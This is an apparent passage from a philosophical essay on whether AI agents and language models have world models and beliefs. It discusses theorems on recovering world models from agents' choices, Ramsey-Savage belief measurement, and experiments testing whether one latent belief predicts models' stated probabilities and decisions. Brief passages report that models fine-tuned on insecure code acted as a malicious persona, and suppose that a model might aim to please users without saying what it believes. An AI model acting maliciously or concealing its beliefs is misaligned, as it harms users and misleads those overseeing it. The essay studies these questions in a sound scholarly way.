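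Training seems to produce an internal record of the board readily. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found evidence of one in several other language models, and Singh and colleagues cite work that found one in a network with a single layer. One likely reason is that a network that has worked out the board once can use it to help decide whether each possible move is legal. If so, we should expect similar records wherever a system has to answer many questions about the same changing situation, which gives representationalists some reason to expect them in people too.

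A dispositionalist can also accept this reason, because it concerns how a system comes to have its dispositions. Dispositionalists and representationalists would still disagree about a program that checked each square afresh. Suppose someone extended both programs to discuss the game, say who was winning and admit their mistakes, all equally well. A dispositionalist would have to credit them with the same beliefs about the discs, but a representationalist would first want to know whether the program that checked each square afresh ever stored what it had worked out.

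## An agent that can reach many goals: reading a model of the world from its choices

The Othello network keeps a record of where the discs are, but an agent that has to achieve goals also needs to know what its actions will do. Engineers call this a world model, meaning information that is good enough to predict how an environment changes and responds to actions. Some agents have one because their designers built it in. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals that take several steps, an examiner can work out a model of its environment just from what it would choose, even if nobody has looked inside the agent.

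### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking an action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, P. The agent always sees which state it is in, and can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a list of estimates of these probabilities, each with a limited error.

The simplest goals are to bring about a certain state at once, at the next step or eventually. Other goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have the goal of either repairing a machine, which takes a series of actions, or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

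The agent has a policy, a rule that fixes what it does given its goal and what has happened so far. Richens and colleagues assume that it never chooses at random. They measure its performance against that of the best possible agent, using a failure rate, δ. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, one with a failure rate of 0.25 must achieve it at least 60 per cent of the time. The agent must stay within its failure rate for every goal up to depth n. They assume nothing about how the agent was built or trained, or about whether its preferences are consistent.

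They prove that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate of every P, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The estimates therefore improve as the agent masters deeper goals or fails less often.

### Ten pushes at a door

Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens with probability 0.7 on each push and then swings shut. An examiner gives the robot a goal it can reach in two ways. It can press the left button and then open the door at most k times in ten pushes, or press the right button and then open the door more than k times in ten pushes. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its best strategy is to press the button for the more likely outcome.

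| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The best possible robot presses the right button for every k up to 6 and the left button from 7 onwards. The examiner divides 7 by the ten pushes and estimates the probability at 0.7. The estimate's accuracy is partly luck, since any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would make the robot switch at the same point. With a hundred pushes, a switch at 70 would narrow the range to about 0.694 to 0.704.

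A worse robot may still switch at 7. If it pressed the wrong button there, its chance of success would be 0.38 instead of 0.62, so its failure rate by the theorem's measure would be at least 38 per cent. A robot with a lower failure rate can't make that mistake. One with a failure rate of 50 per cent could switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving the examiner an estimate of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

Even an agent that performs very poorly must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. In a thousand pushes, the door will almost certainly open between 650 and 750 times. A robot that bet on more than 750 openings would hardly ever succeed, so a robot that achieves even a tenth of the best possible success rate can't make that bet. The theorem is less informative about rare events. If the door had one chance in a thousand of falling off its hinges, a robot facing a hundred pushes should bet that it won't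 fall off, which is the same bet it should make if the door could not fall off at all.

The examiner only has to find out which button the robot would press for each k, without watching it push anything. So although the theorem covers agents that are good at every goal up to a certain depth, the proof needs only about as many goals for each probability as there are pushes.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering. In tests with up to 50 repetitions, the procedure's average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the procedure still worked. However, these agents planned with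 a learned model, which the procedure had no direct access to. The experiment therefore shows that an examiner can recover such a model from outside, but it doesn't show that agents designed without a model have one anyway.

### Agents that look one step ahead

An agent that cares only about the next state doesn't need a world model in this sense. Suppose the robot wants the door open now and can either push it or kick it. Its choice to push shows only that pushing is at least as likely to work as kicking. The probabilities might be 0.7 and 0.5, 0.07 and 0.05, or equal. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect one-step agent put no limits on any single probability. The thermostat, likewise, needs to respond correctly to the current temperature but doesn't need a model of how the room will behave over the next hour.

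Comparisons do carry some information, however. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much for an agent that perfectly pursues a single fixed reward. If the examiner starts out treating all possible environments as equally likely, learning the agent's policy gives her n log m bits of information, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, enough to specify which action is best in each state. Specifying the probabilities exactly would take infinitely many bits, so an agent with one goal may act perfectly while knowing very little about its world.

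### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

Real agents often choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

If an agent's choices can be random, its failure rate has to be below one half. A robot that tossed a coin to pick a button would succeed half the time whatever the door was like, and the best robot could do at most twice as well. A robot can therefore have a failure rate of one half without knowing anything about the door. To do better, it must favour the likelier alternative whenever that alternative is much likelier than the other, and the examiner can look for the point where its preference changes.

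The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains it by how the goals are stated. They concern what really happens, not what the agent observes, and they have no time limit. A robot in the dark can therefore press a button and then move at random until it has pushed the door ten times, without knowing that it has reached the door. Only the choice of button requires knowledge. If the goals concerned what the robot observes, and everything looked the same to it, it could perform perfectly while knowing nothing about the door. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. The extension therefore tells us less than its title suggests about ordinary agents, which we usually judge by results they can notice and by how long they take.

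Cifuentes also shows that less general agents have models. "At most 7 openings in ten pushes" covers 968 sequences of successes and failures, and an agent might be bad at goals with so many alternatives. Cifuentes needs only goals with two alternatives, such as a run of openings or a run of failures. The best robot would rather bet on three openings in a row (0.34) than on one failure (0.30), but would choose one failure over four openings in a row (0.24). These two choices show that the probability of an opening is between about 0.68 and 0.72, a narrower range than the earlier one from ten pushes.

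Other papers relax the assumptions in different ways. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, proved that agents able to carry out a wide range of intentions stated in language must have partial models of the world, covering the actions relevant to those intentions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent does well on average, rather than on every goal, and points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent draws distinctions its goals never test. For example, a robot might have an excellent model of the warehouse doors but no information about the colour of the walls, if none of its goals depend on that colour.

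### What "contain" means

The proof in the 2025 paper shows that the agent's policy determines the probabilities. A policy covers what the agent would do in every situation and with every goal, including many it will never have, so the theorem is about the agent's dispositions. It does not establish that the agent relies on its model, as "need" suggests in the conference version's title, *General agents need world models*, or that the model is somewhere inside the agent, as "contain" suggests in the other title. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan, and that they make no deeper claims about what it knows.

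A robot could satisfy the proof's conditions with a stored list of answers. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. With ten pushes for each, the examiner has 20,000 questions to ask. An engineer who knew the environment could store the right answers in a small file. The robot could then look up which button to press and wander at random until it had made its ten attempts. The examiner would extract as good a model from this robot as from one that planned every move, although the file records only "left" or "right" for each question.

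Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and present this as a challenge to Brooks, who built robots without stored maps. If Kirsh is right that Brooks was rejecting only inner symbols of a certain kind, the theorem does not contradict him, since it would also be true of a robot without such symbols. Engineers use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that it covers everything from learned simulators to models that generate video, and that even a policy can count as containing an implicit world model.

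Dispositionalists should welcome a proof that we can work out from suitable dispositions how likely the door is to open. But the robot's dispositions are only some of those we expect from a believer. A person who thought the door opened seven times in ten could say so, warn a colleague that it sticks, and be surprised if it stuck five times in a row. The robot with the file might do none of this, just as the Othello network couldn't tell anyone who had more discs until it had more training.

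### Could a machine manage without an inner model?

The representationalist's best reply is that no machine anyone could build would have such dispositions without a compact model inside it. Ten pushes can produce 1,024 different sequences. The examiner can assign any set of these to the left button, such as all those in which the door opens exactly twice but not twice in a row, and the rest to the right. That makes 2¹⁰²⁴ possible questions, or about 10³⁰⁸, for a single door. As with Block's conversation machine, no list could hold all the answers. A robot that did well on every question would have to calculate its answers, and the most efficient way to do that is to store a number close to 0.7 and work from it.

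This is a good argument about an agent that has mastered all those goals, but the proof uses only a few of them. The fewer goals a theorem requires, the more agents it covers, and the more easily a list can satisfy it. So the results that strengthen the theorem as a claim about behaviour also make it weaker evidence for an inner model. A representationalist could point out that the file has seven rights followed by three lefts for the door, which looks a lot like a tally of seven out of ten. But if that is enough to represent the probability, then having the right dispositions is nearly enough to have the representation, and dispositionalists and representationalists have little left to disagree about.

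Two recent papers do prove something about an agent's internal states. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has to work in several environments without being told which one it is in. For example, a robot might serve two office buildings with identical corridors. At a certain junction, it must turn left to reach the lift in one building and right in the other. If its memory were the same at the junction in both buildings, it would behave the same way in both, and so do badly in at least one. A robot that does well in both must therefore have something different in its memory when it reaches the junction in each building.

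Yamin and colleagues admit that this difference might be tiny, such as a single stored digit that marks the building but carries no information about what the robot's actions would do there. To prove that the probabilities can be decoded from the memory, they must also assume that the memory holds enough information to estimate how well each action would serve a set of goals that test one-step predictions. That assumption is about the memory itself, so the examiner can't check it just by watching the robot succeed.

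Nayebi adds the assumption that an agent remembers only the distinctions its tests require. If two such agents both do almost perfectly on the same tests, their memories must group past experiences in the same way, so each memory could be translated into the other. This is close to what the representationalist wants, but an agent with spare memory may keep distinctions the tests don't require, and grouping experiences in the same way doesn't determine what form the memory takes.

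The representationalist therefore needs evidence about particular machines. A first test could check that the agent succeeds at goals it never encountered in training, and at more of them than its memory could list. A second test would need to check whether its choices depend on the same internal state. If they do, and an engineer changes the robot's stored 0.7 to 0.4, the robot should switch buttons at 4 instead of 7 and also start planning routes that avoid the door. If the robot instead looked up each answer in a file, changing one entry would alter only that answer.

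Li and colleagues ran this kind of test when they edited the Othello network's internal board. Richens and colleagues warn that such tests risk circularity, because assuming that an agent will respond sensibly to changes in its model is almost the same as assuming that it has one. This warning applies to anyone who assumes a sensible response, but not to an engineer who makes the change and then counts the agent's mistakes, since the agent could fail.

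According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), agents built on language models usually have only fragments of a world model, scattered across their prompts, weights, stored documents, tools and the code that controls them. Such an agent could behave as if it had one model of the door while engineers found parts of it in five places. This would not be a problem for a dispositionalist, but a representationalist would have to say whether the parts together make up one representation.

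### Ramsey's crossroads

The idea of reading beliefs from choices is much older than these theorems. In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly someone believes something by how she would act on it. His example was a traveller at a crossroads who thinks she knows the way but isn't sure, and who could walk across the fields to ask someone. How far she would walk depends on how confident she is. Suppose the wrong road would delay her by an hour, and she would spend at most 15 minutes on asking. Her degree of belief that she has the right road is then 1 − 15/60, or 0.75, because avoiding a one in four chance of losing an hour is worth 15 minutes.

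This works only if we know how much she minds losing time. Ramsey solved this by starting with a proposition that she didn't care about for its own sake and was equally willing to bet on or against. He could use bets on it to measure how much she valued various outcomes, then use those values to measure her other beliefs. Leonard Savage took the approach further in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that if someone's preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, exactly one set of probabilities makes sense of them as attempts to get the best expected result.

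Nayebi's theorems use similar bets. An agent's correct bet on whether an event will happen shows only whether the event is more likely than not, since the right bet is the same whether the chance is 0.6 or 0.9. To find the chance itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that makes no mistakes, the estimate is off by at most 0.05.

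The standard objection to Savage is that other beliefs fit the same choices if we also change the desires. Suppose a woman would rather have £10 if it rains than £10 if it stays dry. Savage would conclude that she thinks rain is more likely, and further bets might put her degree of belief at 0.6. But she would make the same bets if she thought the chance of rain was one in three and money was worth three times as much to her on a wet day, perhaps because she would need a taxi. Savage's result gives a unique answer only because he assumed that a prize is worth the same whatever happens. The economist Robert Aumann raised this objection in a 1971 letter to Savage, using the example of a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation and who would have little use for winnings if she died.

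Richens and colleagues avoid the objection because they recover the real probabilities rather than the agent's beliefs. They start from a goal that the examiner has set and from the agent's actual success at it. Savage's method, by contrast, can assign beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts purely at random, and it doesn't show whether those beliefs are true.

Their method has Savage's problem, though, as an account of belief. A robot might mistakenly think the door opens only four times in ten. If it tries to meet the examiner's goals, it will switch buttons at 4, and the examiner will correctly conclude that it believes the probability is about 0.4. The theorem doesn't cover this robot, because the robot fails too often, but Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers an agent's own model if we assume that the agent has one and acts on it.

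Suppose another robot also thinks the probability is 0.4, but likes pressing the right button 93 per cent as much as it likes meeting the goal. It will press the right button up to 6 and the left from 7 onwards, just like a robot that knows the true probability. The examiner will therefore extract 0.7 from its choices, even though it believes the probability is 0.4.

She could identify this robot by swapping the buttons, since it would then switch at a different point. But no such test would rule out every odd desire, just as watching the woman with the umbrella couldn't. She would learn more by loosening the hinges so that the door opens nine times in ten, then letting the robot push it for a while. If the robot then switches at 9, its choices depend on how often the door opens, which a fondness for one of the buttons can't explain.

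## Language models that estimate, decide and bet: testing for a single underlying belief

An examiner can use the buttons a robot would press to work out how often it expects a door to open. A language model can also state a probability when asked, so researchers can compare its estimates with its choices. If it puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 40 per cent, they can check whether it also recommends the tests and accepts the bets that would suit someone who believed that.

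In 2024, philosophers had better evidence about what language models store than about how consistently they act. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) reviewed five conditions that philosophers have placed on inner representations and argued that language models meet them all. One condition is that the representations are related to each other in the same way as the things they represent. In an experiment they describe, researchers gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, a few examples of reds, each with the three numbers a screen uses to display it. The model could then give suitable numbers for blues. It seems to have stored how colours are related, and to have needed only a few examples to match those relations to the numbers.

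Goldstein and Levinstein did not conclude that the models had beliefs, because beliefs also have to guide action in a stable way. Slightly rewording a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which they considered the most serious threat to the idea that it has beliefs and desires. One reply they suggested is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another, running on the same model, wants to write a good poem. Another is that a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. They left the matter open and called for experiments on how much a model's behaviour changes with the prompt.

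In the 2026 journal version, Goldstein and Levinstein add that coding agents divide a large task into parts, run tests and revise plans that fail. It is natural to describe this in terms of beliefs and desires, but they call the question of whether the agents have them "genuinely open" because users set the agents' goals, each session starts without any memory of the last, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of goals. The third reason can be tested, but the first two are weak. The transit company sets most of Jones's goals while she is driving her streetcar, and the agents in Smallville kept a file of memories.

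In "What Does ChatGPT Want?" (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman describe what such a test would have to show. As interpretationists, they hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, this means finding fairly simple, coherent sets of beliefs and desires that predict the system accurately. A separate desire for every action would fit anything a system did but be useless for prediction. The test does not require looking inside the system because, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, interpretationism requires no particular inner states and no consciousness.

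### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, carried out a test of this kind on nine models. They used three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and one model each from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM families. The models considered 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Medicine: does this patient have chronic kidney disease? The profiles came from a US health survey and gave details such as age, weight and blood pressure history.
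- A game of deception: is this player a werewolf? In Werewolf, most players try to work out who the hidden werewolves are, and the werewolves try to eliminate the others. The models read transcripts of games between AI systems.
- Social science: which of two versions of a survey experiment produced the higher average answer?

Smolin and Wilder asked each model sixteen questions about each case, each in a separate prompt. Three were about likelihood. The model had to state a probability, choose a range that contained it, and choose a description from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no further guidance, and the other twelve formed four groups of three. The questions in each group look different, but anyone who is only trying to get the best average result should give all three the same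 answer. In one group, the instructions were as follows, where *p* is the probability that the patient has the disease:

| What the prompt says | When to say yes |
|---|---|
| Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% | *p* is at least 1/3 |
| A bet wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not | 2*p* is more than 1 − *p*, so *p* is more than 1/3 |
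| Failing to screen a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one | 2*p* is more than 1 − *p*, so *p* is more than 1/3 |

The other groups used thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent, which correspond to bets that win 4, 9 and 19 points.

Smolin and Wilder then asked whether one number per case could account for all sixteen answers. They call the number *z* and interpret it as the model's degree of belief that, say, the patient has the disease. Nobody observes *z*. Statisticians call such a quantity a latent variable, and infer it from its supposed effects. For each yes-or-no question *j*, the supposed effect is

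logit Pr(yes to question *j*) = α_j + β_j × logit(*z*).

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The constants α_j and β_j can differ between questions but are the same for every patient. β_j is positive, so a higher degree of belief makes a yes more likely. Together the constants fix a threshold, the value of *z* at which the model is as likely to say yes as no. β_j also determines how sharply the model switches from no to yes around that threshold. Suppose the threshold is one third. If β_j is 2, a model with a degree of belief of 0.2 says yes 20 per cent of the time, and a model with a degree of belief of 0.5 says yes 80 per cent of the time. If β_j is 10, these figures become 0.1 and 99.9 per cent, and the model behaves almost like the robot that changes buttons at a definite point. When the question asks for a probability, Smolin and Wilder assume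 that the answers scatter around *z* itself.

The test is informative only if the formula is simple. A single number can encode any behaviour if we can decode it however we like, because its first sixteen digits could list the sixteen answers. Smolin and Wilder allow *z* to affect decisions only as a degree of belief should.

### How well one number predicts the rest

They estimated the constants from 80 per cent of the cases and tested the formula on the rest. For each new patient, they worked out *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. Then they worked out *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the answers.

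For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Both measures were much lower for weaker models and broadly rose with the models' scores on a general index of ability. In weaker models, a higher *z* was only loosely connected with a greater chance of a yes, while stronger models came closer to switching from no to yes at a threshold.

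Smolin and Wilder also gave each case a second hidden number, because a model's answers might depend on two things, such as how ill a patient is likely to be and how much it matters to find out. Adding this number did not noticeably improve the predictions, and neither did replacing the formula with more flexible curves.

A harder test was to predict kinds of decisions that the formula had never been fitted to. Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate constants with a rule that a model's threshold depends on the one stated or implied in the prompt, as it should if the model understands its instructions. They fitted this rule to two of the three kinds of instruction and predicted decisions under the third, for example fitting it to stated thresholds and costs and then predicting bets. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted decisions in the third, and finally predicted decisions where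 both the domain and the kind of instruction were new. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked nearly all pairs correctly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For weaker models, they were much less accurate than before.

This is the most important result in the paper, because it supports reading *z* as a degree of belief. If *z* is a degree of belief of 0.25, we can work out that a bet at 4 to 1 is worth taking, because a quarter of 4 points is more than three quarters of 1 point. If *z* were merely a score for how unhealthy a patient sounds, we could still use it to predict which of two patients a model was more likely to bet on, because the model would answer yes more often to every question about the sicker-sounding patient. But we couldn't predict whether the model would bet on either of them at 4 to 1 unless we had already watched it bet.

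Researchers who want to know what a strong model believes may not need to ask all sixteen questions. The model's stated probability alone predicted better than guessing by over 90 per cent of the margin that Smolin and Wilder got from its other answers combined. For example, if guessing ranked 50 per cent of pairs correctly and the other answers together ranked 90 per cent correctly, the stated probability alone would rank at least 86 per cent correctly. The stated probability was a much poorer guide to weaker models.

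The strongest models also treated matching questions alike. Weaker ones often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the same decision when the prompt described it in terms of costs. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since someone who dislikes risk might do the same. They suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief too, because their answers still vary systematically with *z*, but that these degrees of belief may not be probabilities.

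### Studies that find incoherence

Other researchers have found that what language models say does not match what they do. The title of a 2025 paper by Arka Pal and colleagues says that the models' confidences "Don't Align With Their Actions". According to *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Pal and colleagues tested whether models bet in the direction their stated beliefs suggest. For example, a model might say that an event is 60 per cent likely but turn down a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't, even though, by its own estimate, accepting would gain it 0.8 points on average.

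A model can refuse one such bet and still have a settled belief. If it turns down 2-to-1 bets whenever its degree of belief is below 70 per cent and accepts them otherwise, its bets depend regularly on its beliefs, and an observer who knows about its caution can predict them. Similarly, a person who refuses to gamble can still have beliefs about which horse will win. The model's refusal would count against a settled belief if it accepted the same bet on events it considered less likely, with no pattern to its choices. Smolin and Wilder therefore look at many answers about many cases before deciding whether a model is coherent.

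Yamin and colleagues criticised Pal and colleagues for not working out exactly when beliefs and actions ought to match. They proposed two tests, which they present as a way to apply Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use without examining the model's internals. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a certain condition, and in a separate conversation asked it what to do about the same patient. They used several families of models and diagnostic tasks from four areas of medicine.

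The first test is whether a model's stated probability reflects all the information it used. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 20 per cent chance of being ill, but recommends treatment for only fifty of them. Fifteen of those fifty turn out to be ill, compared with five of the other fifty. The model must have picked up some sign of illness that affected its decisions but not its stated probabilities. In the actual experiments, the model's decision and stated probability together predicted which patients were ill better than the stated probability alone.

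A model that made decisions and stated probabilities at random would pass this test, since its decisions would contain no information about anyone's health. So the second test is whether a model's decisions shift in a consistent direction as its stated probabilities rise.

Both tests make a single assumption about what the model wants, which is that the value it puts on a decision depends only on whether the patient is ill. Without this assumption, we could explain any behaviour by supposing that the model wants to make whichever decision it makes for each patient, just as we could suppose that the woman with the umbrella only wants to move as she does. Yamin and colleagues admit that no observation could distinguish a model with beliefs about illness from one whose preferences vary with the signs of illness, and they choose to call both cases belief.

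Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated probabilities are imperfect summaries of what guides the models' decisions, but only slightly imperfect for the strongest models. This fits Smolin and Wilder's results well, though the agreement is less surprising because Bryan Wilder worked on both papers. If a model's degree of belief is 0.25 for one patient and 0.15 for another, it may give "20 per cent" for both and still treat only the first. A single belief, measured imprecisely by one report, would therefore produce the pattern that Yamin and colleagues found. Having no single belief could produce it too, so their results alone don't decide between these explanations. Smolin and Wilder could do more to separate them because they estimated *z* from many answers. They then checked how much a decision revealed about the true outcome beyond what *z* did. For highly capable models, the average excess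 was below 5 per cent of the rate at which the outcome occurred.

A third group of studies compares a model's beliefs with one another. Chacha Chen and colleagues call language models "not (consistently) Bayesian" in the title of a 2026 paper, which Smolin and Wilder cite for evidence that the models' stated beliefs break the rules of probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports frequent violations of three such rules when the answers come from different conversations. The probabilities of all the alternatives should add up to 1, a claim should not be more probable than a more general one that it implies, and two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. The stronger models mostly obeyed these rules within a single conversation.

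A model can fail in these ways and still pass Smolin and Wilder's test, which checks each claim separately. In one of their Werewolf games, the model takes the view of one player, and exactly two of the six other living players are werewolves. The probabilities it gives for each of the six being a werewolf should therefore add up to 2. A model that gave each of them a 60 per cent chance could pass the test by betting in line with that belief, even though its probabilities would add up to 3.6. It would accept an even bet on each of the six being a werewolf, then win two bets and lose four.

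Beliefs should also change by the right amount when new evidence comes in. If a player has a one in three chance of being a werewolf and then does something that werewolves do twice as often as villagers, Bayes' theorem raises the chance to one in two. *From Prompts to Posteriors* finds that models in a guessing game and a simple artificial world do not make such changes accurately unless they reason first. Smolin and Wilder's prompts always asked for reasoning before the answer, so this does not contradict their results either. Ability matters here as well, since *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites research in which larger models broke various rules of logic and probability less often than smaller ones.

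So the studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Strong models usually choose in line with the probabilities they state, but those probabilities are rounder and less complete than whatever drives the choices, and they can conflict with probabilities the same model gives elsewhere. People's beliefs have all these faults too. The studies do conflict with any claim that language models in general are ideal reasoners, but interpretationism requires only that we can predict the models well enough by treating them as roughly rational.

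### Whose belief is it?

Inconsistency between conversations matters less if each conversation has its own believer. To investigate this, Smolin and Wilder gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 thirty cases from each domain and asked for reasoning without a final number. For each case they collected five pieces of reasoning, which differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. They then restarted the model five times from the end of each piece and asked for a probability each time, giving 750 answers per model in each domain.

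Answers that followed the same reasoning were more alike. Typically, about half of the variation among a model's answers to one case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. This share doesn't show how large the differences were, because the total variation could have been small. But in a second experiment, with twenty pieces of reasoning per case and all sixteen questions, Smolin and Wilder could usually predict an answer better, and sometimes much better, from other answers that followed the same reasoning than from answers that followed different reasoning. The latter still helped somewhat.

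It seems that the model's weights (the numbers set in training) make certain conclusions about a patient likely, and that the model then settles on one during a particular conversation. Geraldine, who is sure at lunch that her son doesn't smoke and equally sure at night that he does, is one person with a mixed set of dispositions. We could describe a language model in the same way, as one unsteady believer, or we could say that it supports many steadier believers.

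Anyone who prefers the second description has to avoid dividing the model too finely. If every answer had its own believer, no believer would ever contradict itself, and beliefs would predict nothing. Beckmann and Butlin's account of Goldstein and Lederman's view includes a limit on how finely we may divide a system. Smolin and Wilder's method can help set this limit because it measures how much our predictions improve when we treat conversations separately.

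David Chalmers compares the candidates in another 2025 paper, "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models". Beckmann and Butlin report that he looks for a single system that actually processes what we type, persists through the conversation, and has coherent apparent beliefs and desires. The beliefs we ascribe to it in theory should also match those it appears to have. He rejects the model itself because it is an unchanging, abstract mathematical function, and because its behavior varies so much between settings that no single set of beliefs would fit it.

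A particular computer isn't a good candidate either, because a company may send the first message in a conversation to a machine in New York and the next to one in Texas, and each machine may be handling many other conversations at once. The remaining candidate is what Chalmers calls a virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation on whatever hardware. But some services switch between models mid-conversation, so Chalmers favours the *thread*, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. If a service sends the easy questions about a patient to a fast model and the hard ones to a slower one, there are two virtual instances but one thread.

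The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that a single mind lasts through a conversation with a language model. The model produces text one piece at a time, running its whole calculation again for each piece. Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one run with the next, and that this is too little to make the runs the thoughts of one mind.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more information passes between the runs. As a model processes each piece of text, it stores intermediate results that later runs can retrieve. They count 64,000 connections in Llama 3 70B between the run for the 101st piece and the hundred runs before it, and each connection carries 128 numbers. These results don't transfer when a different model takes over, so Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

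Birch could answer that the same model can recompute all those stored results from the transcript, so they contain nothing that the transcript and the weights don't already determine. Smolin and Wilder relied on this when they restarted a model from the same text. The new runs gave similar probabilities, although each conversation had continued separately from that point. This suggests that written reasoning is enough to pass on an estimate of a patient's risk when the same model reads it. The experiments don't show whether a second model that read the text would reach the same estimate, which we'd want to know to choose between virtual instances and threads.

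Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that beliefs belong to a persona, a character that the model adopts. When researchers trained models further on the narrow task of writing insecure code, the models behaved like a malicious character in conversations unrelated to code. Other researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Beckmann and Butlin propose two ways of identifying a mind with a persona, one tied to a single conversation and one to the model as a whole, and argue that neither is easy to dismiss.

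Personas can have an obvious effect on a model's apparent beliefs. A model asked to play a sailor who thinks the earth is flat will describe the horizon to fit that belief, then explain in the next conversation how satellites stay in orbit. Smolin and Wilder's method could show whether one *z* predicts a model's decisions across several personas, but they didn't vary the persona in these experiments. The evidence so far best supports using the conversation to predict what a model will do about a particular patient, though the weights are a useful guide when we know nothing about the conversation.

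### A calculator that would also pass

Suppose a hospital uses a simple program that calculates a patient's risk of kidney disease from age and blood pressure, and recommends screening if the risk is above a threshold set by a doctor. That one number predicts all the program's decisions perfectly, so the program would beat all nine language models in the main test on patients. But hardly anyone would say that it *believes* a patient is ill, so a high score on the test is not enough to show belief.

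Interpretationists have a way to exclude the calculator. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that, for Dennett and others like him, a system has beliefs only if interpreting it as having them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact. The calculator fails this test, like the thermostat, because its rule is enough to predict what it will do. But nobody can predict what a language model will say about a bet by working through billions of weights by hand. A statistician could learn to predict the model's bets from past ones without using the word "belief", but would have to start again with each new kind of decision. Treating *z* as a degree of belief worked for kinds of decision that Smolin and Wilder had left out, in domains as different as medicine and Werewolf.

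By the interpretationist's standard, there is now good evidence that strong models have some beliefs. The evidence covers single decisions about questions with two possible answers. It is weaker for desires, since the prompts usually specified what counted as a good result. But knowing what the models were supposed to want reduces the usual difficulty of working out beliefs and desires together, and the strongest models chose accordingly.

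Interpretationists would draw different conclusions from this evidence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention William Child's distinction between those who think that having beliefs *consists* in being interpretable in the right way and those who think only that the two always go together. On the first view, if the predictions keep succeeding, nothing else about the model could show that it lacked these beliefs. On the second, interpretationists can treat the successful predictions as a sign of something else that makes the model a believer.

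A dispositionalist values the same results for a different reason, which is that prediction reveals dispositions. Smolin and Wilder measured several dispositions that belong to believing a patient is ill, such as saying so, recommending a test and accepting a suitable bet. They did not measure whether the model would draw conclusions about the patient's diet, or show anything like surprise at a normal test result. Both matter for Schwitzgebel's belief, and the first also matters for his belief*. The models also did not win or lose anything. The prompts asked whether they would *recommend* accepting a bet, so the study compares two kinds of answer. A model that works in a hospital also orders tests by producing text, but it would be worth checking that it orders the tests it recommends.

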